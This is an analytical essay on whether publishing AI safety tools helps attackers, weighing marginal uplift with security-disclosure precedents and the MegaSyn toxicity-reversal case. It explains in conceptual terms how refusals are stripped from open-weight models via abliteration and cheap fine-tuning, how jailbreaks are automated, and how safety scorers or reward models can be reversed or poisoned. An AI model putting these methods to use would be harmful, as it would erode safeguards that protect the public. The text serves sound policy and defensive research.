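# Does Publishing AI Safety Tools Help Attackers?

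## What the tools do and what uplift means

AI safety tools are the programs and methods that researchers use to test AI models, explain how they work and change how they behave. Researchers usually publish these tools in papers, often with working code, so that others can check the results and build on them. Almost all of the tools are dual-use, meaning that they help both people who protect a system and people who attack it. For example, a program that measures how often a chatbot answers dangerous requests also shows an attacker which requests get through. Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish dual-use tools. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have revived the debate, partly because anyone can now download some very capable ones.

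A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. The developer first trains the model to predict text, then trains it further to be helpful and to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon. This trained declining is called refusal. It depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, so anyone who can edit the weights can edit the refusals. While processing text, the model also computes temporary values called activations, and several of the tools work on those.

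### Four kinds of tool

An evaluation harness is software that runs a set of test prompts through a model and scores the answers. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harness, which does the measuring, from the benchmark, which sets what to measure. One widely used harness is lm-eval. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), written by its maintainers, describes it as a way to run any benchmark the user chooses on any model. In a safety test, the prompts are harmful requests. A judge, either a classifier or a second language model, decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. A developer compares this rate between versions of a model to see whether the new one is safer than the old one.

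The number is less reliable than it looks. Zhao and colleagues examined 57 harnesses and found that fewer than a quarter report any uncertainty in their scores. Users reported about 16,500 problems, and the largest share, 41.4%, arose at the stage where a harness loads models, data and judges.

An AutoML optimizer is software that automatically searches for the settings that give the best score. Training a model involves many settings, which are tedious to tune by hand. Optuna, an open-source optimizer from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, is typical. As Akiba, Sano and colleagues explain in *Optuna* (2019), the user writes a function that takes in settings and returns a score. Optuna calls the function repeatedly, uses the results of earlier trials to choose new settings, and stops trials that start badly. It is usually used for routine choices, such as how many layers an image classifier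 should have. But it works the same way whatever the score measures, so a person who can express "refuses less often" as a number can optimize for that too.

Interpretability methods try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes uses such as monitoring a model's activations for signs of deception while it runs and auditing a model for planted backdoors. This work needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. Someone with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

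A steering method changes a model's behaviour by acting directly on its activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that is too eager to please. When a patient who has fainted objects to its advice to go to hospital, the chatbot agrees that the fainting was probably just stress. To correct this, a researcher writes pairs of statements, one that stands by the advice and one that abandons it, feeds both to the model, records the activations and averages the differences. This average is a steering vector, a direction that the researcher adds to the model's activations at run time, leaving the weights unchanged. The technique takes few resources but is unreliable, since a vector often works less well on tasks that differ slightly from those used to create it. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering vectors can induce harmful behaviour as easily as they suppress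 it. The most important direction here is the refusal direction, which largely controls whether a model refuses. Abliteration means editing a model's weights so that it can no longer express that direction.

### Two routes past a refusal

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. A weight-level attack changes the model itself, altering its parameters so that the safeguards weaken or disappear. An open-weight model that has lost its refusals this way, through abliteration or further training, is a stripped model. Stripping has to work only once, while a jailbreak has to work each time, against whatever defences the developer has in place that day.

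The route open to an attacker depends on their access to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes a scale of access from models that nobody outside the company can use to models with public weights, data and code. Most leading commercial models fall in between, with customers sending requests and receiving answers through an API. An attacker using an API can do little except write prompts, while the developer can filter traffic, watch for patterns and close accounts.

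Some developers leave a gap in this arrangement by letting customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites their result alongside a cheaper one on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. In that case, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the largest current models cost much more to run and retrain. Tse, Galeev and colleagues therefore think, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors, at least when it comes to removing the protections.

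Developers also have fewer ways to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak if the model is open-weight. The developer of a closed model can change the model or its filters, and every user gets the change at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall old copies or make users switch, and an attacker will keep the old version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so open weights may make closed models slightly less secure.

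### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is how much easier, cheaper or more effective an attack becomes because somebody released a tool, compared with what attackers could already do. Measuring it means comparing what happens with the release to what happens without it. Only one of these ever occurs, so the other has to be estimated, and most disputes about a tool are about that estimate.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the comparison into a procedure for judging open-weight models. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the open model, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

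Their own two trial runs gave opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open model fine-tuned on one person let unskilled users produce them, and no good defence was in sight. The verdict on software flaws is from early 2024 and assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, an assumption that needs rechecking with each generation of models.

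To put the comparison into an expression, it helps to borrow from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate the yearly harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage done by a success. Applied to the release of a tool, with a term added for the defenders, this gives

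net change in yearly harm = (N₁ × a₁ × p₁ × h₁ − N₀ × a₀ × p₀ × h₀) − D

Here N is the number of attackers, a the attempts per attacker, p the chance of success and h the harm per success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the release and 0 the world without it. D is the harm that defenders avert only because of the release. The bracket is the marginal uplift, expressed as harm. N reflects who gains the ability. Savings in cost and skill affect a and p, and often N as well, since an easier attack tempts more people. The severity of the result is captured by h.

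Suppose a research group has written a program that automates jailbreaks. If the group releases it, 400 people use it or a similar program, each makes ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $5,000 of harm (all of these numbers are invented). That comes to $1,000,000 of harm a year before defenders respond. The harm the release *adds* depends on what would have happened without it.

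| Without the release (invented cases) | Harm without it | Marginal uplift | Averted by defenders (D) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a similar program: 100 attackers, 2% success | $100,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 | +$600,000 |
| Criminals already trade one and defenders lack it: 380 attackers, 5% success | $950,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | −$250,000 |
| A similar program is already public: 380 attackers, 5% success | $950,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | +$30,000 |

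The program is identical in all three rows, but the effect of releasing it depends on who already has an equivalent. If nobody does, the release does serious damage. If only criminals do, it prevents harm because it lets defenders catch up. If everybody does, it hardly matters. People who defend a release by saying that the knowledge was "already out there" tend to apply the point to attackers and forget that it also shrinks the benefit to defenders.

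The same calculation can account for timing. If nobody has a similar program but a rival would publish one in six months, the release accounts for half a year of the difference, or about $300,000 in net harm.

Real numbers for these terms are hard to find. Murray and colleagues, who modelled how AI systems help with cyberattacks rather than the release of safety tools, advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. Their nine security experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The expression also leaves out the value of the research itself. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their framework, which offers no way to weigh the benefits of openness against its risks.

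Judging releases one at a time can also hide their combined effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk can each look acceptable and still compound into a large one. Twenty releases like the one in the table's last row would together add $600,000 a year, as much as the single release in the top row, even though each tool would change almost nothing by itself.

### When publishing helps the defence

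The standard case for openness comes from software security. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that the security community generally agrees that open security tools do defenders more good than harm, and that adversaries will often get hold of such tools "whether or not they are open sourced". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage and applies the lesson to AI.

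*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It first considers whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, through their own work or someone else's, and if not, whether they can understand and use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who couldn't discover a method alone but can apply it once they read about it.

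According to the same paper, defenders need the resources to look for a fix. An effective fix also has to exist and spread, at a tolerable cost, to everyone who is exposed. Software usually meets these conditions, because the vendor can usually patch a flaw and an update can carry the patch to millions of machines. That is why coordinated disclosure works: a researcher tells the affected developer about a weakness, allows time for a fix, and only then publishes.

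Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to do worse, because misused AI systems often exploit social weaknesses. If a method makes convincing fake text easy to produce, the vulnerability is in the people who read it, and they can't be patched as software can. Software that detects fakes helps only to a limited extent. They concluded that AI researchers could not simply adopt the security community's presumption in favour of disclosure.

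They were writing before chatbots with trained refusals were in wide use, and the tools at issue here fall on both sides of their distinction. A jailbreak against a closed model is much like a software bug, since one company can fix it for everyone. Coordinated disclosure has much less to offer for a method that strips refusals from open-weight models, because there is nobody to notify who could patch the copies already on people's hard drives. Defenders can still learn from such a method, for instance that refusals are a weak safeguard and that it may be better to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that such filtering resists malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, but it protects only future models.

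Shevlane and Dafoe also objected to the excuse that if one researcher holds back, someone else will publish. Each researcher can be right about this and the group can still get a bad result. If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to, the tool appears even if all ten would rather it did not. A conference or journal sets a rule for many authors at once, so its decision can affect whether the tool appears even when no single author's decision would.

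### Findings, code and artefacts

"Publishing the research" can mean publishing a finding, working code or an artefact, and an attacker needs very different amounts of skill to use each. A *finding* is knowledge, such as the fact that one direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. *Working code* applies the finding. An *artefact* is the finished product, such as a model that someone can download and talk to, with its refusals already removed. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly distinguished insights, code and trained weights, because each helps different people.

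Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on jailbreaks and ready-made tools and don't modify the weights themselves. Skilled developers can run public fine-tuning and model-editing software on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain and re-engineer a model in full, and the top tier consists of actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. A finding published without code mainly helps the upper two tiers, who can write the program themselves. Publishing code also helps skilled developers, and publishing an artefact helps everyone. Tse and colleagues stress this interaction between the tiers, because once one capable team has stripped a model of its safeguards and posted the result, ordinary users can download it. The artefact therefore affects N, the number of attackers in the expression above, which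 is one of the quantities that the experts consulted by Murray and colleagues disagreed about most.

AI agents are making it faster to turn a published finding into working code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used them to turn 30 published jailbreak papers into running programs, which took an average of 28 minutes per paper. For 22 of the attacks the agents could consult the original code, but for eight they had only the text of the paper. The attack success rates were on average within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, although individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. The purpose was defensive, to keep safety benchmarks up to date with new attacks. Still, if a jailbreak is published in full detail without its code, an attacker could now recreate the code with perhaps half an hour of machine time. It is less clear how far this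 extends to weight-level attacks, since *Jailbreak Foundry* covers only jailbreaks, many of which consist of a prompt template and a short program around it.

Artefacts have to be hosted somewhere, which helps defenders. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a stripped model down. Determined attackers will find another copy, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal is a significant barrier to many casual attackers. These casual attackers could not have made a stripped model themselves.

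## Security testing tools that criminals adopted

Three programs show how the debate over publishing dual-use tools has gone in computer security. SATAN searched networks for vulnerable machines, Metasploit supplied working code to break into them, and Cobalt Strike helped an intruder control them afterwards. Anyone could download the first two for free. Cobalt Strike was a commercial product, but criminals pirated it.

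### SATAN

In April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, a free program that checked the computers on a network for known security holes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects reports of break-ins, had examined a test version before the release. CERT/CC (1995) explained that SATAN queried the services each machine offered on the network, such as file sharing and remote login. It then applied simple rules to the replies and listed the likely problems, with pointers to the patches. In its exploratory mode it could also scan machines that the user had not named, including other people's.

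Newspapers expected SATAN's release to be a disaster. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) reported that one industry paper had compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection of press cuttings kept by SATAN's developers, includes this line from *The New York Times*: "It discovers vulnerabilities for which we have no solutions." Silicon Graphics had fired Farmer when he made the plan to release it known.

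CERT/CC had already published advisories on most of the holes that SATAN looked for, some as early as 1991. But it still thought the program would raise the threat to sites that had not fixed them, because SATAN was easy to use and anyone could get it. Brown similarly argued that the information was public but hard to find and collate, and that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. SATAN saved both attackers and administrators that work, and CERT/CC pointed out that administrators who ran it on their own systems would see exactly what an attacker would see.

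How much SATAN helped attackers also depends on what tools they already had. They could have used ISS, another scanner that was already free on the internet. CERT/CC recommended ISS to administrators who wanted to prepare for SATAN.

Two days after SATAN's release, ISS's author, Christopher Klaus, mocked the panic in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995). He wrote that the hordes of hackers had failed to appear, and that SATAN needed 32 megabytes of memory and had crashed his 16-megabyte machine. Klaus had a rival product and was writing after only two days, so his post is weak evidence. CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* is a better source, and lists 1,334 reported incidents in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995. Growth in reported incidents fell from 75% in 1994 to 3% in 1995, the year SATAN was released.

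The slower growth in reported incidents doesn't show that SATAN was harmless. CERT/CC thought that growth had slowed partly because newer response teams were receiving some of the reports and sites were handling repeat incidents themselves. Its staff had also become better at recognising when separate reports belonged to one incident. Any of these changes would lower the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Still, the figures don't show the surge that the newspapers had predicted.

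### Metasploit and ready-made exploits

SATAN could show an attacker that a system had a flaw, but the attacker still had to know how to use that flaw to break in. Metasploit, which the programmer H. D. Moore released in 2003, removed much of that difficulty. It is a public library of exploits, which are pieces of code that each use a particular flaw to take control of a machine. The exploits share one interface, so a user can choose an exploit and a target without writing the code. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, use Metasploit to prove that a flaw is a real danger. Criminals and curious amateurs also use it. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept a free version.

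Some of the best evidence on the effect of ready-made exploits is older than Metasploit. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) used CERT/CC's records for 1996 to 1999 to study the three cases with the most incidents, one of which combined two flaws in the same e-mail server. For each case, it compared the number of successful intrusions each month with the dates of disclosure, the fix and the first script (a program that automates the attack).

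| Flaw | Disclosed | First known script | How long intrusions lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf, a directory program on web servers | February 1996 | June 1996 | Until November 1998 |
| IMAP e-mail server, first flaw | March 1997 | May 1997 | A year or more |
| IMAP e-mail server, second flaw | 10 July 1998 | 16 July 1998 | A year or more |
| BIND, which matches internet names to addresses | April 1998 | Almost two months later | Six months |

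Fixes generally came out with the disclosure or soon after. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that intrusions became widespread after attacks were automated, not merely disclosed.

The phf case is the most persuasive, because the flaw was so easy to exploit that an attacker hardly needed a script, yet the vast majority of reported intrusions came after the script appeared. The monthly number didn't rise much until August 1996, six months after disclosure. The script only downloaded the machine's password file. Most of the reported intruders did nothing more, although the flaw would have let them run any command. Many were apparently running a program they didn't understand. In the expression for marginal uplift, the script increased N, the number of attackers.

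The study has limits, some of which Arbaugh and colleagues acknowledged. Victims chose whether to report, and attackers and administrators lose interest in old flaws, so the counts may fall for reasons unrelated to security. The study also has no comparison group. It covers only the cases with the most incidents, so it leaves out any flaw for which somebody published a script that hardly anyone used. Since a script can only follow disclosure, disclosure may still be part of the cause.

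Arbaugh and colleagues were most surprised by how badly administrators maintained their systems. Almost all the reported intrusions could have been prevented by installing a fix that already existed. Administrators took about six months to shut attackers out of BIND, even though it was part of the internet's basic infrastructure.

A new exploit in Metasploit, like the phf script, probably gives the attack to people who couldn't have written it. But Metasploit adds fewer attackers than the exploit has users, because scripts already circulated on public mailing lists before 2003. Someone posted the script for the second IMAP flaw six days after the fix. Metasploit made such code more reliable and easier to find.

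### Measuring the effect of disclosure

Later researchers counted attacks without waiting for victims to report them. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. They searched nine weeks of traffic to 14 honeypots, recorded between November 2002 and December 2003, for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws.

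Their results don't fit a simple rule that publication causes attacks. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until somebody published the flaw, and then fell rapidly. So some attackers already knew about these flaws, and publication seems to have helped the defence. But when a vendor patched a flaw that wasn't yet public, attacks spiked before they declined. Such a patch discloses the flaw, because it shows attackers what the vendor changed, and many users take weeks to install it. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks.

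Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks in that period, so the estimates are based on few cases. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which may be the most damaging.

A second group of studies used a much larger source, the alerts that intrusion detection systems raise when traffic on a company's network matches the pattern of a known attack. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) analysed more than 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007 to test whether it helps to keep a flaw private at first. It compared 345 flaws disclosed through programmes such as the Zero Day Initiative, which pay researchers for their discoveries, with 12,904 flaws disclosed in other ways. Attackers were just as likely to eventually exploit the flaws from the paid programmes, but they started later, and the total number of alerts was lower.

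Two of these researchers then compared full disclosure, in which the discoverer of a flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the discoverer tells the vendor first. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) found that full disclosure shortened the delay before attacks and slightly widened their reach, but slightly reduced their total volume. Their later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), also found that full disclosure makes attacks spread faster and further, but found no change in total volume. The effect on spread was larger when many flaws were disclosed at the same time, perhaps because attackers choose moments when security staff are busy.

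The three studies disagree about the volume of attacks, but they agree that early publicity makes attacks start sooner. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, an article for the LSE business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They took this as a sign that publicity had sped up defenders too, since attackers drop a flaw when it stops working.

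These findings are less independent than they look, because the studies share authors and the 2016 article describes a log of the same size as the 2008 one, 2.4 billion alerts, collected at 960 firms. An alert records an attempted attack, whether or not it succeeds, so the number of alerts could stay constant while the harm changes. For example, an attack in the first week reaches more unpatched machines than the same attack in the tenth. Also, no one randomly assigned flaws to full or limited disclosure.

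Most of this work concerns information about flaws, whereas the dispute over Metasploit is about working code. Kenna Security, which helped businesses decide which flaws to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied code more directly in their series *Prioritization to Prediction*. They found that attackers gain a head start when exploit code comes out before the patch. This fits what Arbaugh and colleagues saw in the 1990s, but the correlation may not be causal, because people tend to write exploits for the flaws that attackers want most.

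The older data also come from a time when a person with some skill had to turn a description into a working attack, which took two to four months in three of the four cases in the table. AI agents can now do the equivalent for a published jailbreak in about half an hour, so withholding the code may delay attackers much less than it did.

### Cobalt Strike and the action against pirated copies

Cobalt Strike is a test of the opposite policy, since its makers never gave it away. Fortra, which now owns it, sells it to security teams that want to rehearse an attack on their own network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* says attackers use it to find weaknesses in a network, get in, and keep operating once they are inside. The last use made the program valuable, because it gives the operator a server for controlling many infected machines at once,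 which a gang would otherwise have to build itself.

Criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike, a security testing tool, and removed the licence protection. They used these cracked copies to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Microsoft, attackers used one against Ireland's Health Service Executive in 2021. They had taken over more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom, and the attack forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft also reported that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

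Those numbers measure use, and the marginal uplift is smaller. Ransomware gangs had other malware before they had Cobalt Strike, and some of these attacks would have happened with different software. But criminals don't usually bother to crack a program unless it saves them something, and a tool that professionals maintain and test is probably better than what most gangs could write.

In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share information about threats, went to court in the United States. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* described a change of approach for the company, which had previously targeted the control servers of one malware family at a time. It would now work with Fortra to remove illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's legitimate security testing tool, wherever they were hosted. The Record's *Malicious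 use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the court order allowed the three organisations to notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take the servers hosting the copies offline. This cut the criminals off from the machines they had infected.

The Record reports that police forces joined in through Operation Morpheus, a three-year effort led by Britain's National Crime Agency that ended in July 2024 with a coordinated takedown. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and by March 2025 the providers had taken down 593 of them, or 86%.

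Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation fell by 80% over about two years, and that the time attackers could keep operating dropped to less than a week in the United States. Fortra attributes much of the shorter time to software that automatically finds suspect servers, verifies them and notifies the hosting companies.

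The 80% fall in copies of Cobalt Strike is a good result, but the figures come from the vendor, which has an interest in them. More importantly, they count copies of one program, not attacks. A gang that loses Cobalt Strike can switch to a similar program, such as the open-source Sliver. If most gangs did so, harm could fall by much less than 80%. Switching takes time and retraining, so the benefit is probably not zero, but nobody can calculate it from these figures.

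Criminals obtained the program even though it was sold under licence, but selling it that way gave someone the legal standing and the motive to pursue pirated copies. No one could bring the same case over Metasploit, because anyone may copy it.

### Laws against the tools themselves

Two attempts to restrict such tools by law mostly caused trouble for researchers. The first came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", chiefly to stop companies from selling surveillance systems to repressive governments. The controls applied to systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and to technology for developing it.

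The controls caused trouble because security testers and spies use technically similar exploits. When the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to implement the controls in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need an export licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague or report it to a foreign vendor. That year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers win prizes for demonstrating new flaws, because of the legal complications. The United States renegotiated with the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

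Germany had run into a similar problem with its own criminal code. Section 202c, in force since August 2007, makes it an offence to prepare for illegal access to data by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit that crime. It wasn't clear whether a scanner or a password tester had such a purpose, and some German researchers took their tools offline or moved them abroad. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints about the law as inadmissible, reasoning that the law did not threaten the complainants. The court held that a program must have been intended for crime, not merely be usable by a criminal.

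Both rules came to depend on purpose, because security testers and criminals used the same code. This protects researchers, but the law barely addresses a tool that its author publishes in good faith and others abuse. Until the rules were clarified, the uncertainty mainly affected people who wanted to stay within the law, since anyone planning a break-in already intended to commit a more serious crime.

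### Does the precedent hold for AI models?

Cable and Black, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), supported open security tools in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* (2024). They reported a consensus among security professionals but cited no measurements of attacks to support it. The studies above find that publicity speeds up both attackers and defenders, and that ready-made code brings in unskilled attackers. These findings are compatible with the consensus but don't establish it.

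The consensus also depends on patching. Suppose publishing an exploit adds $10,000 of harm in the first month, and patches halve the monthly harm every month after that (the numbers are invented). The total is $10,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds $20,000. Now suppose a published method for stripping refusals from an open-weight model also adds $10,000 of harm in the first month. No patch can reach the copies that people have already downloaded. If nothing else changes, the total harm reaches $120,000 after a year and continues to grow. As people move to newer models, the monthly harm will fall only if those models are harder to strip.

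Ransbotham and Mitra did not condemn full disclosure, mainly because the attacks ended sooner. That reason doesn't apply to a stripped model, because the person running it doesn't want to repair it. The administrator of a web server with the phf flaw, by contrast, was a potential victim and had every reason to install the fix, even if it took two years. Cable and Black draw much the same distinction. They think built-in protections can work well when the person running a model wants to prevent harm, but accept that "many protections will inevitably be circumvented" when that person intends harm.

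Cable and Black suggest defending the targets instead. If criminals use a model to find flaws in software, the best protection is software with fewer flaws, so patching the targeted software still helps. This works only when people can repair the target, which they can't in Cable and Black's other example, faked sexual images of real people. For that case, they suggest only filtering the training data of future models and supporting the victims.

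The campaign against Cobalt Strike would also be hard to repeat against stripped models. It worked by switching off servers that intruders need to control other people's machines. A stripped model can run offline on its owner's computer, so deleting the public version doesn't disable copies people have already downloaded.

The developer of a closed model can update it for everyone, so defending against jailbreaks doesn't involve the months of delay that Arbaugh and colleagues found. But a jailbreak is harder to fix completely than the phf flaw, which existed because the programmers had forgotten to filter out one character. Filtering that character closed the hole. A refusal is a learned tendency, so there is usually no single faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse a published jailbreak and block similar wording, but a variant may still get through. Advance notice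 is still useful, but it only lets the developer make a partial repair.

Evaluation harnesses fit the precedent best. Like SATAN, they report weaknesses to whoever runs them, and a developer can act on the report before releasing a model. Defenders of AI systems may need such tools more than network administrators did. In 2026 guidance quoted by CyberScoop, CISA says the key distinction of open-source software is that government agencies can assess the code directly, without relying on the vendor's word. An open-weight model doesn't offer the same assurance. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA wants organisations to treat an open AI system as proprietary software if they can't see enough of its training data and process. Buyers can't learn how a model behaves by reading its billions of weights, so they have to test it, and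 small organisations will often depend on tools that others have published.

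## A toxicity predictor turned to designing poisons

Drug companies check molecules for danger partly with toxicity predictors, which are models trained on the measured effects of known chemicals to estimate how poisonous a new one would be. In 2022, scientists at a small American firm reported that they had used such a predictor to search for poisons. Researchers have since cited the case as an example of dual-use AI, but they disagree about how much the method would help someone who wanted a weapon.

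### The conference exercise

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its program MegaSyn generates candidate molecules and scores them. Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on research that might affect chemical and biological weapons, invited the firm to explain how someone might misuse its technology. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the firm, told Chemistry World that he and his colleagues had an answer within five minutes. MegaSyn normally lowered a molecule's score if its predicted toxicity was high, and they could make it raise the score instead.

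Urbina started the search and left it running overnight. It took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac and produced 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included VX, a nerve agent whose exact structure the team had not entered, and other known chemical weapons. Many of the rest were new, and the model predicted that some were more toxic than VX. Urbina was disturbed by how ordinary the work was. The firm had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX.

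The firm's chief executive, Ekins, writes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the team didn't make or test any of the new molecules, or check whether anyone could make them. He and Urbina wrote a short commentary on the exercise with two specialists in dual-use research, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022.

Ekins describes the datasets and software behind the exercise as widely available, but MegaSyn belonged to the firm, which had not licensed it to anyone. Ekins and his coauthors left many details out of their draft, and the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove more. They also kept the list of molecules private, although people e-mailed to ask for it.

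The paper therefore reported a finding but released no working code or other artefact. The usual form of coordinated disclosure was impossible because no vendor could patch the weakness. Instead, the researchers told people who work on chemical weapons threats, first at the conference and later in a briefing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

### Reversing a score

MegaSyn's search has two parts that many AI systems share. A generator proposes candidates, and a scorer ranks them so that the search can concentrate on the best. In its simplest form, the score is

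score = usefulness − w × predicted harm

where w sets how heavily harm counts. Suppose that w is 1 and that two candidates are equally useful, at 6 points each, but one has a predicted harm of 1 and the other of 9 (the numbers are invented). The safer candidate scores 5 and the harmful one −3. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, they score 7 and 15, and the same search now heads for the harmful one. The expensive part, which is collecting data on harm and training a predictor, carries over intact. The same reversal is possible with other measures of harm, including safety test suites such as HarmBench, which an attacker can use as a target.

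Reversing the score isn't always enough to produce something dangerous. Most arrangements of atoms are not workable molecules and most strings of words are not sentences, so a search that optimized only for harm could easily produce nonsense. Some other part of the system has to keep the output realistic. Urbina took the known weapons in MegaSyn's output as a sign that it was producing realistic molecules and not "generating crazy, weird things".

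OpenAI ran into the same effect by accident while training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text people rated worst. That alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language. Together, the two flips led the model to produce "maximally bad output" that was still fluent.

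Attackers can sometimes derive a scorer even when nobody has published one. Developers of open-weight models often release a base model, which has had no safety training, alongside an aligned version, which has. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that the difference between the two works as a safety score. If the aligned version is much less likely than the base model to give a certain answer, that answer is probably harmful. They reversed the score to favor harmful answers by combining the two models' predictions during text generation, with no further training. They warned that stronger alignment could therefore make the reversed score more useful to an attacker.

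The experiments covered small models from four families. Zhou and colleagues report that the method doubled the harmfulness of the base models, but the effect was smaller when compared with a base model given a malicious instruction. For Llama 2, the base model with that instruction gave harmful answers 21.3% of the time on average, compared with 37.0% for the combined method. A control that contrasted the base model with itself under a different instruction, without using the aligned version, reached 28.0%. The aligned version therefore contributed about nine percentage points. Much of the danger came from the base model, which had no trained refusals to remove. The attack also needs the full list of probabilities that each model assigns to possible next words, so it is practical mainly against open-weight models.

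More recent work shows that a little retraining can reverse a scorer too. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so that the language model learns to give better ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) further trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer marked as better. The reward model then preferred harmful answers in seven other areas as well. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model that the reward model was built from.

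An attacker who already has a reward model's weights gains little from this, because flipping the sign of its output is easier. The result should worry developers more, because a small batch of bad data could reverse the reward model they use to train their next model, and they might not notice until they tested the new model.

### How much the exercise would help an attacker

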